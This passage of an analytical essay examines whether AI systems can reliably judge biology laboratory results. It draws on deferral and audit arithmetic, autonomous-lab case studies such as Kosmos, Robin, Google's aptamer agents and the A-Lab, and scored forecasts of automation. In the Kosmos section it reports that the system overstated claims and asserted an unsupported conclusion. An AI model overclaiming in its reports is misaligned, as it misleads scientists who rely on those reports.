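A model can remain just as certain on unfamiliar data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on patients from a different source. The models' sets of possible answers were meant to include the right one for 90% of patients but did so for only 22% to 25%. One model's sets each held a single answer, which was wrong for roughly three-quarters of patients, so a rule that deferred only uncertain cases would have sent none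 of these patients to a doctor.

### Checks that do not use the model's confidence

A laboratory can check a model by mixing in hidden controls, which are samples with known results, without telling the model which samples they are. If the model misjudged 17.5% of them, as in the deferral example, it would have only a 2% chance of judging 20 out of 20 correctly. But controls tend to be easy to judge. In BatchBench, the best method recognised 66.5% of positive-control images but only 3.5% of reference-compound images, so a model could pass this check and still fail on most of the screen. The controls' positions should also vary, or a model may learn to recognise the well instead of the sample.

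Controls can also expose a bad batch before any model judges it. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for cell images, discarded batches in which the average difference between samples and their nearest negative controls was far from the usual value. Manual checks found extensive contamination or imaging faults in such batches. However, a batch of unusually powerful drugs could fail the same test.

Running an agent several times reveals unstable answers but misses a mistake that it makes every time, as with the bright spots in BIABench. Many single-assay models always give the same answer for the same image, so rerunning them reveals nothing. Taking a second image or growing fresh cells is more useful.

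A second assay with different sources of error can expose a fault in the first. To check a western blot, for example, the laboratory might measure the same protein with an instrument that does not use antibodies. The second assay would still miss any mistake made before the two methods diverge, such as swapped tubes or contaminated cells. If the assays disagree, someone still has to work out which one is wrong.

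Experts can audit the model by judging a random sample of the results it did not defer to them, without seeing its answers. In the deferral example, an audit of 200 results would contain about 7 or 8 errors before the shift and 35 after it, so the change would be easy to notice. The experts' labels could also help recalibrate the model. The experts should examine the readouts and not just the procedure, because a sound-looking procedure in BIABench did not mean that the result was right.

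Audits often miss rare mistakes. If the model misjudged five results that showed a new biological effect, a sample of 200 from 8,000 would have a 12% chance of including any of them. Experts also make mistakes. If they were wrong 8% of the time, as in the earlier example of two pathologists, they would add about 16 apparent errors to the audit, twice as many as the model's real errors before the shift. Experts with the same training as the people who labelled the model's data may make the same mistakes as the model, and so never notice them.

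### Training the next experts

Deferral and audits both require people who can judge results without the model, and people learn to do this partly by judging routine results. Edward learned the plasmid prep through months of failures, and Polanyi's taxonomists needed years of practice. If a model judges 8,000 of every 10,000 results, trainees lose most of that practice. The remaining 2,000 are a poor substitute because they are the hardest cases, and experts may disagree about the answers. Beginners also need to see many ordinary blots to recognise an odd one.

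A shortage of experts might not become obvious for years, because existing experts would keep the audits working until they retired. Trainees who had always seen the model's answer first might also adopt its mistakes, which would make them less useful as auditors.

To preserve some of the practice, laboratories could have trainees judge a share of routine results before seeing the model's answer, or work through archived cases with answers confirmed by a second assay. Trainees might learn faster from the archive than from ordinary work, because they would get immediate feedback and see more rare faults. But they cannot learn from archived images to notice that a culture smells wrong, and the labels reflect the standards of the time when they were made. Practice on current results also takes some of the time that automation was supposed to save, so a laboratory under pressure may be tempted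 to drop it.

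## Systems that judge results in working laboratories

In some laboratories, a system's interpretation of one experiment determines what the robots or staff do next. A wrong judgement there wastes reagents and weeks of work, unlike a wrong answer on a benchmark. People usually still choose the question, decide what to measure and check the results, although developers often call these systems autonomous.

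### Adam, Eve and a yeast laboratory in Sweden

In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) credits Ross King with the idea of a general-purpose robot scientist. King's group presented the first one, Adam, in 2009. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain chemical reactions but not which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. Adam proposed candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism, grew strains that lacked them and compared the growth curves. The group chose the question, model and readout, and repeated some of the tests by hand. A second robot, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery and used the results to choose which to test next.

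King is also the senior author of the Chalmers University of Technology study by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, which runs on Eve's equipment. It forms a hypothesis about yeast in four steps:

1. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts for patterns shared by strains that lack a gene, such as sensitivity to lithium.
2. A regression on older measurements from 4,678 strains finds which patterns go with high or low levels of an amino acid. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.
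3. The system turns the association into a test. Lithium-sensitive strains tended to have little arginine, so adding arginine should protect yeast from lithium.
4. Agents based on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, write several experimental plans, pick one and translate it into instructions for the robots.

People set the scope, prepared stock solutions, carried some plates and files between machines, and reviewed each plan for safety. The robots did most of the remaining work.

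To decide whether the data support a hypothesis, the system measures how cloudy each culture becomes over 20 hours and takes the area under that curve, A, as the amount of growth. It then fits a model whose main part is:

log A = β₀ + β₁T + β₂c + β₃Tc

T is 1 if the stressful chemical is present and 0 if it isn't, and c is the concentration of the added nutrient. β₃ is the interaction term, which measures how the nutrient's effect changes under stress. Further terms cover a negative control, an amino acid with no predicted link to the stress. The program refits the model to 5,000 random resamplings of the data to test whether β₃ differs reliably from zero. Separate mass spectrometry measurements show whether the nutrient built up inside the cells.

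Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone cut it by 2.5% per millimolar. If the two acted separately, caffeine with 5 millimolar arginine would leave 0.466 × 0.975⁵, or about 41%, of normal growth. The interaction cut growth by a further 19% per millimolar, leaving about 14%. The control had a smaller effect and arginine did build up in the cells, so the data supported the hypothesis that arginine makes caffeine more toxic.

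Only one of the first seven hypotheses tested passed every check. In another test, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but did not build up in the cells, so something else may have caused the effect. In three other tests the nutrient had a significant effect in the opposite direction to the prediction, and in the remaining two it had no clear effect. Only two of the five clear effects went the predicted way, which is no better than guessing, so the system was more useful for testing hypotheses than for proposing good ones.

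The negative controls prevented at least one mistake. Glutamate appeared to protect yeast from formic acid, by 9.5% per millimolar, but the control amino acid, alanine, protected it far more. Without the alanine control, the system might have attributed a special role to glutamate.

A regression on the formic acid data ranked the substances in the cells by how well they predicted growth, and the system then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one in stock. Growth under formic acid rose by 7% per millimolar, which Brunnsåker and colleagues count as confirmation. They also warn that both chemicals are highly toxic on their own, so the effect could reflect saturation. For example, if each chemical alone left 20% of normal growth, the model would predict 4% with both. An instrument that never reads below 6% would then make the combination look like a partial rescue. They also report that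 aminoadipate fell inside the cells, where the hypothesis predicted a rise.

The system did part of each of the four judging tasks, but mostly by rules the researchers had written. For example, it discarded any culture that lay too far from the median without checking why it was unusual. Each hypothesis had its own plate, with about ten cultures per condition, so a fault affecting the whole plate could have looked like a consistent result. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting the scope. Yet Brunnsåker's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, which includes an earlier draft of the study, lists designing the experiments, performing them and analysing the data among the author's own contributions.

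### Robin and the expert's prompts

*Robin* (2025) describes how FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, gave a group of AI agents the broader task of finding a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature and proposed using drugs that block an enzyme called ROCK to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People ran the experiments on cultured cells, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to test next. After further rounds, it identified ripasudil, an existing eye drug, as the most potent of the compounds tested.

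Robin drew conclusions and chose next steps, but its analysis agent, Finch, relied heavily on prompts written by experts to give reliable results. Those experts may already have decided which cells to count and which controls to compare, so it is hard to say how much of the judgement was Robin's.

Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that the work has since appeared in *Nature*, and describes the laboratory evidence as preliminary. ROCK inhibitors were already candidate treatments for other retinal diseases, including the wet form of macular degeneration. Robin added the connection to debris clearance in the dry form. The cell experiments support that connection but can't show that the drug would help a patient.

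### Kosmos and the step from data to meaning

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, does no laboratory work. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and choosing further analyses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked experts to check them. The experts did not see Kosmos's code or citations. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support in the literature. The reported percentages imply these counts:

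| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Still, the gap between analysis and interpretation is probably real. Mitchener and colleagues say one reason for it is that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. Evaluators also found that it made excessively strong claims.

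One of its seven featured discoveries shows how this can happen. Kosmos was trying to find out how a genetic variant lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes. It had a list of 12 proteins that switch genes on or off and whose binding the variant might disturb. It checked several databases to see whether any of these proteins controlled the five nearby genes. One protein, ATF3, gave a significant match (p = 0.042) based on two of the five genes, but a second database entry for ATF3 gave p = 0.31. If none of the 12 proteins mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one match with p below 0.05. Kosmos nevertheless made ATF3 a step in its proposed mechanism. Mitchener and colleagues found other data linking one of the genes to diabetes, but those data don't test the role of ATF3.

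People also did much of the checking of measurements. Collaborators got the best results when they gave Kosmos clearly labelled and properly normalised data, and in a study of Alzheimer's disease they had already done the quality control. Kosmos was not good at analysing raw images or sequencing files. In another project, it reached the same conclusions as a team's unpublished work on how cooling protects the brains of mice, and its estimates for the 15 leading substances were almost identical to the team's. But it also claimed to rule out a competing explanation, although testing that explanation required measurements over time, which the dataset did not contain.

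Each finding in a Kosmos report typically rests on 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues have no reliable automatic way to identify the wrong ones, so a scientist who wants to build on a finding has to check it.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI connected one of its GPT models to a robot-run laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that designs and installs such laboratories. The researchers chose the goal of making a protein cheaply outside living cells. The model proposed recipes, robots mixed them and measured how much protein each produced, and the model used the results to propose more. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports unprecedented speed in designing and repeating experiments. The project is better evidence about speed than about judgement, because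 yield for cost determines which recipe is best, regardless of how the model interprets the results.

### Google's sticky molecules

Google published several papers on autonomous laboratories in October 2026. Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, asked agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a particular protein. The researchers chose the proteins, the assay and a budget of about 1,000 designs per round. In each round, they exposed the DNA to protein attached to magnetic beads, pulled the beads out and sequenced what had stuck. Agents analysed the counts and designed the next set. One of the proteins was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle:

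| Round | New designs that bound myoglobin | Binders that bound only myoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 75.0% |
| 2 | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 19.1% |
| 3 | 184 of 549 (33.5%) | 72.4% |

After the first round, the agents used more G-quadruplexes, which are compact four-stranded folds. Most of the binders in the second round also stuck to other proteins. An agent traced 97% of these to G-quadruplexes without human help. The agents then moved 72% of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and these designs produced 180 of the 184 hits in the third round.

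The agents could find the problem because the experiment had good controls, including beads with no protein and tests against other proteins. Before correction for the bare beads, the share of DNA sequences that looked enriched on myoglobin rose from 6.5% to 12.4% and then to 29.9%, so the second round would have looked like progress without the controls.

An agent also noticed when a correction would do harm. The analysis subtracted from each sequence's score the part that its attraction to bare beads would predict:

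corrected score = s − (a + b × k)

Here s is the enrichment on the protein, k is the enrichment on bare beads, and a and b come from a regression. For thrombin, a clotting protein, b was −0.263, so subtracting bk would have raised the scores of sequences that stick to the beads, by about 1.05 for one with k = 4. In checking whether the measurement was valid, the agent rejected the correction for thrombin and proposed comparing the two enrichments directly.

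Cutts and colleagues independently checked only eight candidates, all for thrombin, by making each one individually and measuring its binding. The results agreed well with the pooled experiment (correlation 0.90), but the four strong binders all drew on published sequences, and the entirely new ones bound weakly or not at all. They did not run this check for myoglobin or test whether any design could distinguish its target from a closely related protein. They also had no human team working with the same data and budget for comparison, and a biologist who saw that one shape stuck to everything would probably have dropped it too.

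Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents the work as a step towards autonomous laboratories. But according to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots.

### A dilution that went wrong

VERID, the other main system in Google's announcement, keeps a continuous record of every liquid, container and pipette tip on a robot's workbench, along with video. Delley, Coller and colleagues tested it with food dyes in water, which are cheap and make faults easy to measure (*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, 2026).

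In one test, an agent had to dilute four dyes by half, 11 times in a row. It saw from the plate reader's measurements that each step had diluted three of the dyes by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 instead of 2, and that supposedly identical samples differed widely. The agent suspected poor mixing.

A human operator then watched video taken from the side. The robot had placed its tips at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so it carried forward about 69% of the dye instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed flat against the bottom and could not release their liquid properly. The agent was right that the dye had not mixed, but more mixing at the same height would have done little. After the operator found the cause, the agent raised the tips and moved liquid between the bottom and top of each well. The average dilution improved to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step.

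In a drug experiment, this mistake could have been serious. Eleven twofold dilutions reduce the concentration 2,048-fold, but eleven 1.45-fold dilutions reduce it only about 60-fold, so the last well would have contained about 34 times the intended dose. Repeating the experiment would have produced the same error, and a model given only the final table might have greatly overestimated the drug's potency.

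An agent solved a similar problem by itself. One of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver too little dye. That channel had stayed dry while the other seven mixed the stock, so the agent repeated the mixing with a different channel left dry. The shortfall moved to the newly dry channel. The original channel had been working properly, and the other seven had delivered about 41% too much because dye clung to their inner walls. The agent had chosen an experiment that distinguished between two explanations, which the agents in LabBench often failed to do. Its task was easier, though, because dye tests are quick and inexpensive and the cause lay in the equipment, whose every movement VERID had recorded.

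### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known dispute over automated judgement concerns inorganic materials, not biology. In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. People had selected the targets from computer predictions. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software analysed each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. If the software found too little of the target, the laboratory tried another recipe.

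Outside chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, objected that the software had fitted many of the patterns poorly and had failed to account for disorder. Two metals might alternate like the squares of a chessboard in an ordered crystal, but they occupy the same positions at random in a disordered one. Both crystals can produce nearly the same strong peaks, and only weak extra peaks reveal the order. The predictions assumed ordered crystals, so the software could misidentify a known disordered compound as a new ordered one. The critics concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

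The A-Lab team replied that a person could have analysed the patterns more carefully, but said their aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That reply is a stronger defence of the robots than of the claim of discovery, because a laboratory can make a powder successfully and still misidentify it. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab paper later received a correction, after outside researchers had questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

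Biologists could run into the same problem with any classifier that has a fixed list of labels. In the A-Lab, the mistake also affected what the system did next, because it stopped making attempts after an apparent success.

Sisson also reports that people still handle breakdowns there. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the robots stop and a graduate student, sometimes in bed, receives an alert and tries to fix the problem through the laboratory's cameras. A misread diffraction pattern triggers no such alert, and in this case the error went unnoticed until chemists outside the laboratory found it.

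### What such cases can show

Google's agents diagnosed a misleading assay from its data, and the Chalmers system found an interaction that fitted its prediction. These successes show that such results are possible, but not how often a laboratory could expect them. If one run in ten produces something valuable, a company that makes 50 runs can publish a paper reporting five discoveries. Mitchener and colleagues report that early runs for three of their seven discoveries gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal".

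The Chalmers group could have tested randomly chosen nutrients as a comparison, to see whether the system's 60,000 facts improved its choices. Another study from Google's programme, *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026), did include comparison groups. It divided 5,000 protein designs into four arms of 1,250 and put them all through the same three rounds of screening, so a difference between arms is unlikely to be due to an easier assay.

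People chose yeast growth, protein yield and DNA enrichment as readouts before the systems started, which settled much of what would count as a good result. Kosmos faced more open-ended questions, and its interpretations were its least accurate statements. An automated laboratory that improves a number round after round may still be unable to determine whether that number measures the right thing.

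Faster analysis can also increase the number of ideas waiting to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. It names checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month. When it had 12 ideas a month, it could test most of them, so the order hardly mattered. If AI raises the number to 40, the laboratory has to leave out 30, and its results depend much more on which 10 it picks.

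## Forecasts of automation and how they have fared

Few forecasts about AI in biology mention judging results. Most give a date for a great discovery or a benchmark score, so readers have to infer how much judging a system would do by then. Forecasters have arrived at these dates by setting goals, extending trends in scores and polling panels.

### Goals and essays

The most distant date comes from *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), in which the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed building an AI system by 2050 that does top-level science largely on its own and makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Other scientists should also be unable to tell its work from that of the best human researchers, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Such a system would have to do all four judging tasks. Because Kitano was setting a goal rather than making a prediction,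 missing the date would not prove him wrong. Nobel committees also often wait decades before rewarding a discovery, so a system might succeed long before its success was recognized.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a bolder forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He expected biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress within five to ten years of its arrival. He had in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has robots or people run them, so his forecast also covers judging the results.

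This forecast is hard to score because the second period starts only when powerful AI exists. If powerful AI arrived in 2026, the deadline falls between 2031 and 2036, but anyone who thinks it hasn't arrived can keep moving the deadline. Models now meet Amodei's definition much more clearly in mathematics than in biology. In LabBench, GPT-6 Astra met only about half of the criteria on a laboratory's core decisions. Amodei also expected some things to stay slow however intelligent the system was, such as experiments that must wait for cells and animals to grow.

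Some predictions have no date, so they cannot be proved wrong. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects AI models to run experiments in fully automated laboratories, analyse the results and devise new experiments from them, which would include nearly all of judging. He bases this on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power have tended to beat methods built on experts' knowledge.

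### Extrapolating from benchmark scores

In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI extrapolated from existing trends. It expected models to solve benchmarks of open-ended questions about laboratory protocols by 2030, and a public test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins within a few years. Predicting these structures does not involve judging experimental results. Answering protocol questions is closer, because finding a fault in a procedure is part of troubleshooting, but the questions include no results to examine.

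OpenAI forecast a much shorter timeline. When it introduced GeneBench-Pro on 30 June 2026, it thought that at the current pace models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, meaning that the best models would score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 28.7% of the time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored below 5% when the company began building the original GeneBench.

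Whether those two scores point to saturation depends on the curve drawn through them. Suppose that GPT-5 scored exactly 5% and that Sol reached 28.7% eleven months later. Extending the trend for another six months gives:

| What stays constant each month | Score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The number of points gained | 42% |
| The factor by which the odds of passing grow | 55% |
| The factor by which the score grows | 74% |

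The odds are the share passed divided by the share failed, so the second curve flattens as it approaches 100%. Even the steepest curve falls well short of saturation. OpenAI may instead have been thinking of the latest jump, from 12.0% for GPT-5.5 to almost 17 points higher for Sol. Four more jumps of that size would bring the score above 95%.

The next gain was much smaller. In OpenAI's September results, GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1%, only about 5 points above Sol. That score lies between the first two curves, which give roughly 34% and 39% for mid-September. It was therefore a mistake to expect a much steeper curve, but progress hadn't stalled, even if a change in the testing accounts for some of the gain since June.

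OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it scored 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks. A similar gain on GeneBench-Pro would raise the score to about 46%, but reaching 90% would require a gain of more than 50 points. With less than four weeks of the year left, the forecast was almost certainly too fast.

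### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses laboratory troubleshooting problems. The typical answer was some time after 2030, but testing then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025.

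Scores have continued to rise. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the new model scored about 61% on the test, compared with 21.6% for experts. It did equally well on an updated version that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. The model's scores exclude questions it refused to answer. It scored only about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, though, and did worse than earlier models on a molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised knowledge.

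The experts' low score may help explain the panel's mistake. To predict when a model will match people, a forecaster needs to know how well the people do, and could naturally assume that virologists do well on virology questions. If the panel overestimated the virologists, its forecast date would have been too late even if its view of AI was accurate.

GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on the troubleshooting test, well over twice the experts' average. The test covers part of a judge's work, because troubleshooting means explaining a bad result and deciding what to change. But the question writers had already noticed that something was wrong and chosen which facts to include. When the same model was given a laboratory's raw records in LabBench, it met fewer than half of the criteria for reading quantities and spotting poor data.

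In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reported forecasts of a much broader milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. AI could take over judging Western blots decades earlier without affecting these answers, and laboratory work may not count as mainly non-physical.

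Anthropic reported in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) that 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how quickly it would improve. Employees see more of the company's research than outsiders do, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to work there.

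These two surveys are more consistent than the dates suggest. A system whose ideas succeed once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300. It could make a great discovery and still be useless for judging ordinary results, because a laboratory can't discard hundreds of wrong judgements to get a few right ones.

### Cheap checks in mathematics, slow ones in biology

AI's recent progress in mathematics has encouraged people to expect the same in biology. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best limit of 240.

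Ada Fang, Zitnik and colleagues explain why biology may not follow mathematics and the search for better computer programs. In those fields, checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing and is often instant, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the few that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose one idea in a million is right. If a computer can check each idea for a tenth of a cent, finding a right one costs about $1,000 on average. If each check requires a $100 assay, finding one costs about $100 million. A laboratory can afford to search with assays only if someone first rejects most of the bad ideas, which takes good judgement.

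One assay also seldom settles whether an idea is right, whereas a valid proof needs only one check. In the earlier example of the 1,000 drugs, each positive blot multiplied the odds of a real effect by 8. An idea with a one-in-a-million chance would need eight positive blots in a row to become more than 90% likely, even if their errors were independent.

Slow feedback also makes it harder for models to learn. A system working on mathematics can find out within seconds whether an attempt succeeded, while a laboratory with a two-week assay gets 26 rounds of feedback a year.

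The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) suggests that this difference already affects which systems succeed. It found only nine systems that completed the whole cycle of discovery. In seven, a mechanical or computer-run check decided whether a result was right. An eighth relied on its developers' own claim. Only CAMEO, a 2020 system for optimising materials, was externally validated by a physical experiment. The survey appeared in August, before Google published its aptamer work. It also warns about systems in which one language model reviews another's ideas, because selecting ideas that please the reviewer builds the reviewer's biases into the results.

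The effort of checking matters most for choosing experiments and drawing conclusions. It matters less for reading measurements, because a second stain or a dilution series is fairly quick and the laboratory can reuse the labels for training. This fits the benchmark results, in which models did best on routine measurements from flat images.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Scores for two successive OpenAI models give a rough test of this. The last column shows how much of the distance to a perfect score the newer model covered:

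| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Share of the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 54% |
| BioBasicsBench | 43.8% | 66.7% | 41% |
| GeneBench-Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% | 7% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% | 4% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 1% |

The first and last rows fit the argument well. Performance improved greatly in mathematics but barely changed on the more open-ended LifeSciBench. The middle rows fit less well. Astra improved a lot on BioBasicsBench, although some of the benchmark's readouts are ambiguous. It improved only a little on GeneBench-Pro, even though that benchmark, like mathematics, has exact answers that a program can mark.

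A better explanation might be whether the agent can check its own work as it goes. An agent doing mathematics can test a formula on small cases. In GeneBench-Pro, a wrong analysis gives a number that looks as plausible as the right one, and only the people who simulated the data know which is right. In real laboratories, a wrong result usually looks just as plausible, and nobody knows the right answer.

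### The case for faster progress

Scores on a test can look flat shortly before they rise. Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored about 22% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and then Astra scored almost three times as much. Scores on GeneBench-Pro have risen quickly by most standards. Sol solved nearly six times as many problems as GPT-5.2 while using about two-thirds as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces. Scores on LifeSciBench could jump too. Developers can simulate as many problems like those in GeneBench-Pro as they want for training, but these will contain only the faults that developers think to include.

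Automated laboratories might supply the real data that biology lacks. *Black-box data* (Naef and Bronstein, 2026) argues that laboratories should produce measurements for machines to learn from, even if people can't read them. Models that predict protein structures were trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that took five decades and perhaps $50 billion to build. Nobody is likely to spend that much again on every other part of biology, so Naef and Bronstein recommend cheaper, noisier measurements in much larger numbers. Both have a commercial interest in the idea, because Naef co-founded a company that combines large-scale data generation with AI models, and Bronstein works with it.

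They support it with an experiment on handwritten digits, in which a model was still more than 90% accurate after training with 100 wrongly labelled images for every correct one. This is possible when the bad labels are random. If 100 random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, each digit gets about 10, and the one correct label brings the true digit's count to 11. With enough images, a model can learn from that small lead. A batch effect, however, pushes many labels in the same direction. If most of the 100 bad labels named the same wrong digit, more data would only reinforce the mistake.

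If people can't read data of this kind, a model has to, so the first task is automated by design. But an expert auditing the results could no longer check them by looking at the readout, as a biologist could with the missing clusters in BIABench. The laboratory would need a second assay that people can read, at least for a sample of the results.

More robots don't necessarily make each test quick, either. Cutts and colleagues point out that automated laboratories have had more success in chemistry and materials science, because biologists have to make each new molecule and test whether it works, which is still slow and expensive. The team chose short strands of DNA, which a laboratory can make and test by the thousand. Data will probably accumulate fastest for assays like that, and much more slowly for questions that require tests in animals or patients.

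### The record so far

| Forecast | Deadline | Does it cover judging results? | Record in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitano's challenge | 2050 | yes | a goal, so it cannot be scored |
| Amodei's faster biology | 5–10 years after powerful AI | yes | no agreed starting date |
| Albergotti's automated laboratories | none | yes | cannot be scored |
| Epoch AI on protocol questions | 2030 | only troubleshooting on paper | not yet due |
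| OpenAI on GeneBench-Pro | end of 2026 | yes, for computational data | almost certainly too fast |
| 2025 panel on virology | after 2030 | only troubleshooting on paper | too slow by at least five years |
| 2026 panel on non-physical work | 2047–2050 | as one job among many | not yet due |
| Anthropic staff on a Nobel-level discovery | 2030 | indirectly | not yet due |

Only two of these forecasts can be scored. The panel underestimated models on a test that describes each problem in words, while OpenAI overestimated them on a test in which the agent has to find the problem in the data. This fits the pattern in other benchmarks, but two forecasts are far too few to tell whether people generally expect too much or too little.

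Nobody can score the forecasts that cover judging most fully, because someone who expects automated laboratories soon can always say that the laboratories are a few years away, and a sceptic can always name a task that remains.

### From passing a benchmark to replacing a judge

A model can pass a benchmark without saving a laboratory any work, because the laboratory still has to find out which of the model's answers are wrong. OpenAI, for example, considers current agents too unreliable to replace experts, even though they cost far less. By its figures, an expert would spend 20 to 40 hours on a GeneBench-Pro problem, which would cost $4,000 to $8,000 at $200 an hour, while a model costs several dollars.

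Let E be the hours an expert needs to solve a problem, k the hours needed to check a model's answer, and p the share of answers that are right. Assume that checking catches every error and that the expert then solves those problems from scratch. The average time per problem with the model is:

k + (1 − p)E

This is less than E only if k < pE. If E is 30 hours and p is 37%, the model saves time only if checking takes less than about 11 hours. If p is 90%, the limit is 27 hours. The model's price hardly matters. In practice, checking also misses errors, as the biologist's review of procedure did in BIABench.

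To replace a human judge with a model, a laboratory would have to stop checking most of the model's answers. It could do so only if it knew the model's error rate on its own samples and noticed when that rate changed. Someone would also have to take responsibility for acting on the results. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If they are right, laboratories could take years to replace human judges after a model becomes good enough.

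A useful forecast would therefore specify both accuracy and what the laboratory does with it. For example:

> By 31 December 2028, will a biology laboratory publish a trial in which a learned model judged at least 2,000 consecutive results from one assay, deferred at most 10% of them, and had an error rate on the rest at most 2 percentage points above that of the laboratory's experienced staff? And will the laboratory then have acted on the model's judgements for six months without routinely reviewing them?

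The answer is yes only if both things happen. The laboratory would have to register its plan in advance, use results it produced after the model's training ended, and keep failed runs in the set. The model and the staff would separately decide whether each result showed a real effect, so a false readout caused by a technical error would count as a no. Random audits would be allowed during the six months.

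To compare the model's error rate with the staff's, the laboratory would have to repeat only the experiments on which they disagree, using fresh samples and a second assay. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those results don't affect the difference between their error rates. If each were wrong 8% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 15% of the results, or roughly 300 in 2,000. That would be enough to measure the difference to within about 2 percentage points.

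The question does not cover choosing the next experiment, because the laboratory would never see the results of the experiments it chose not to run. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues came fairly close to meeting the first half of the question with prostate biopsies, but their model deferred 22% of them, more than twice the share the question allows.
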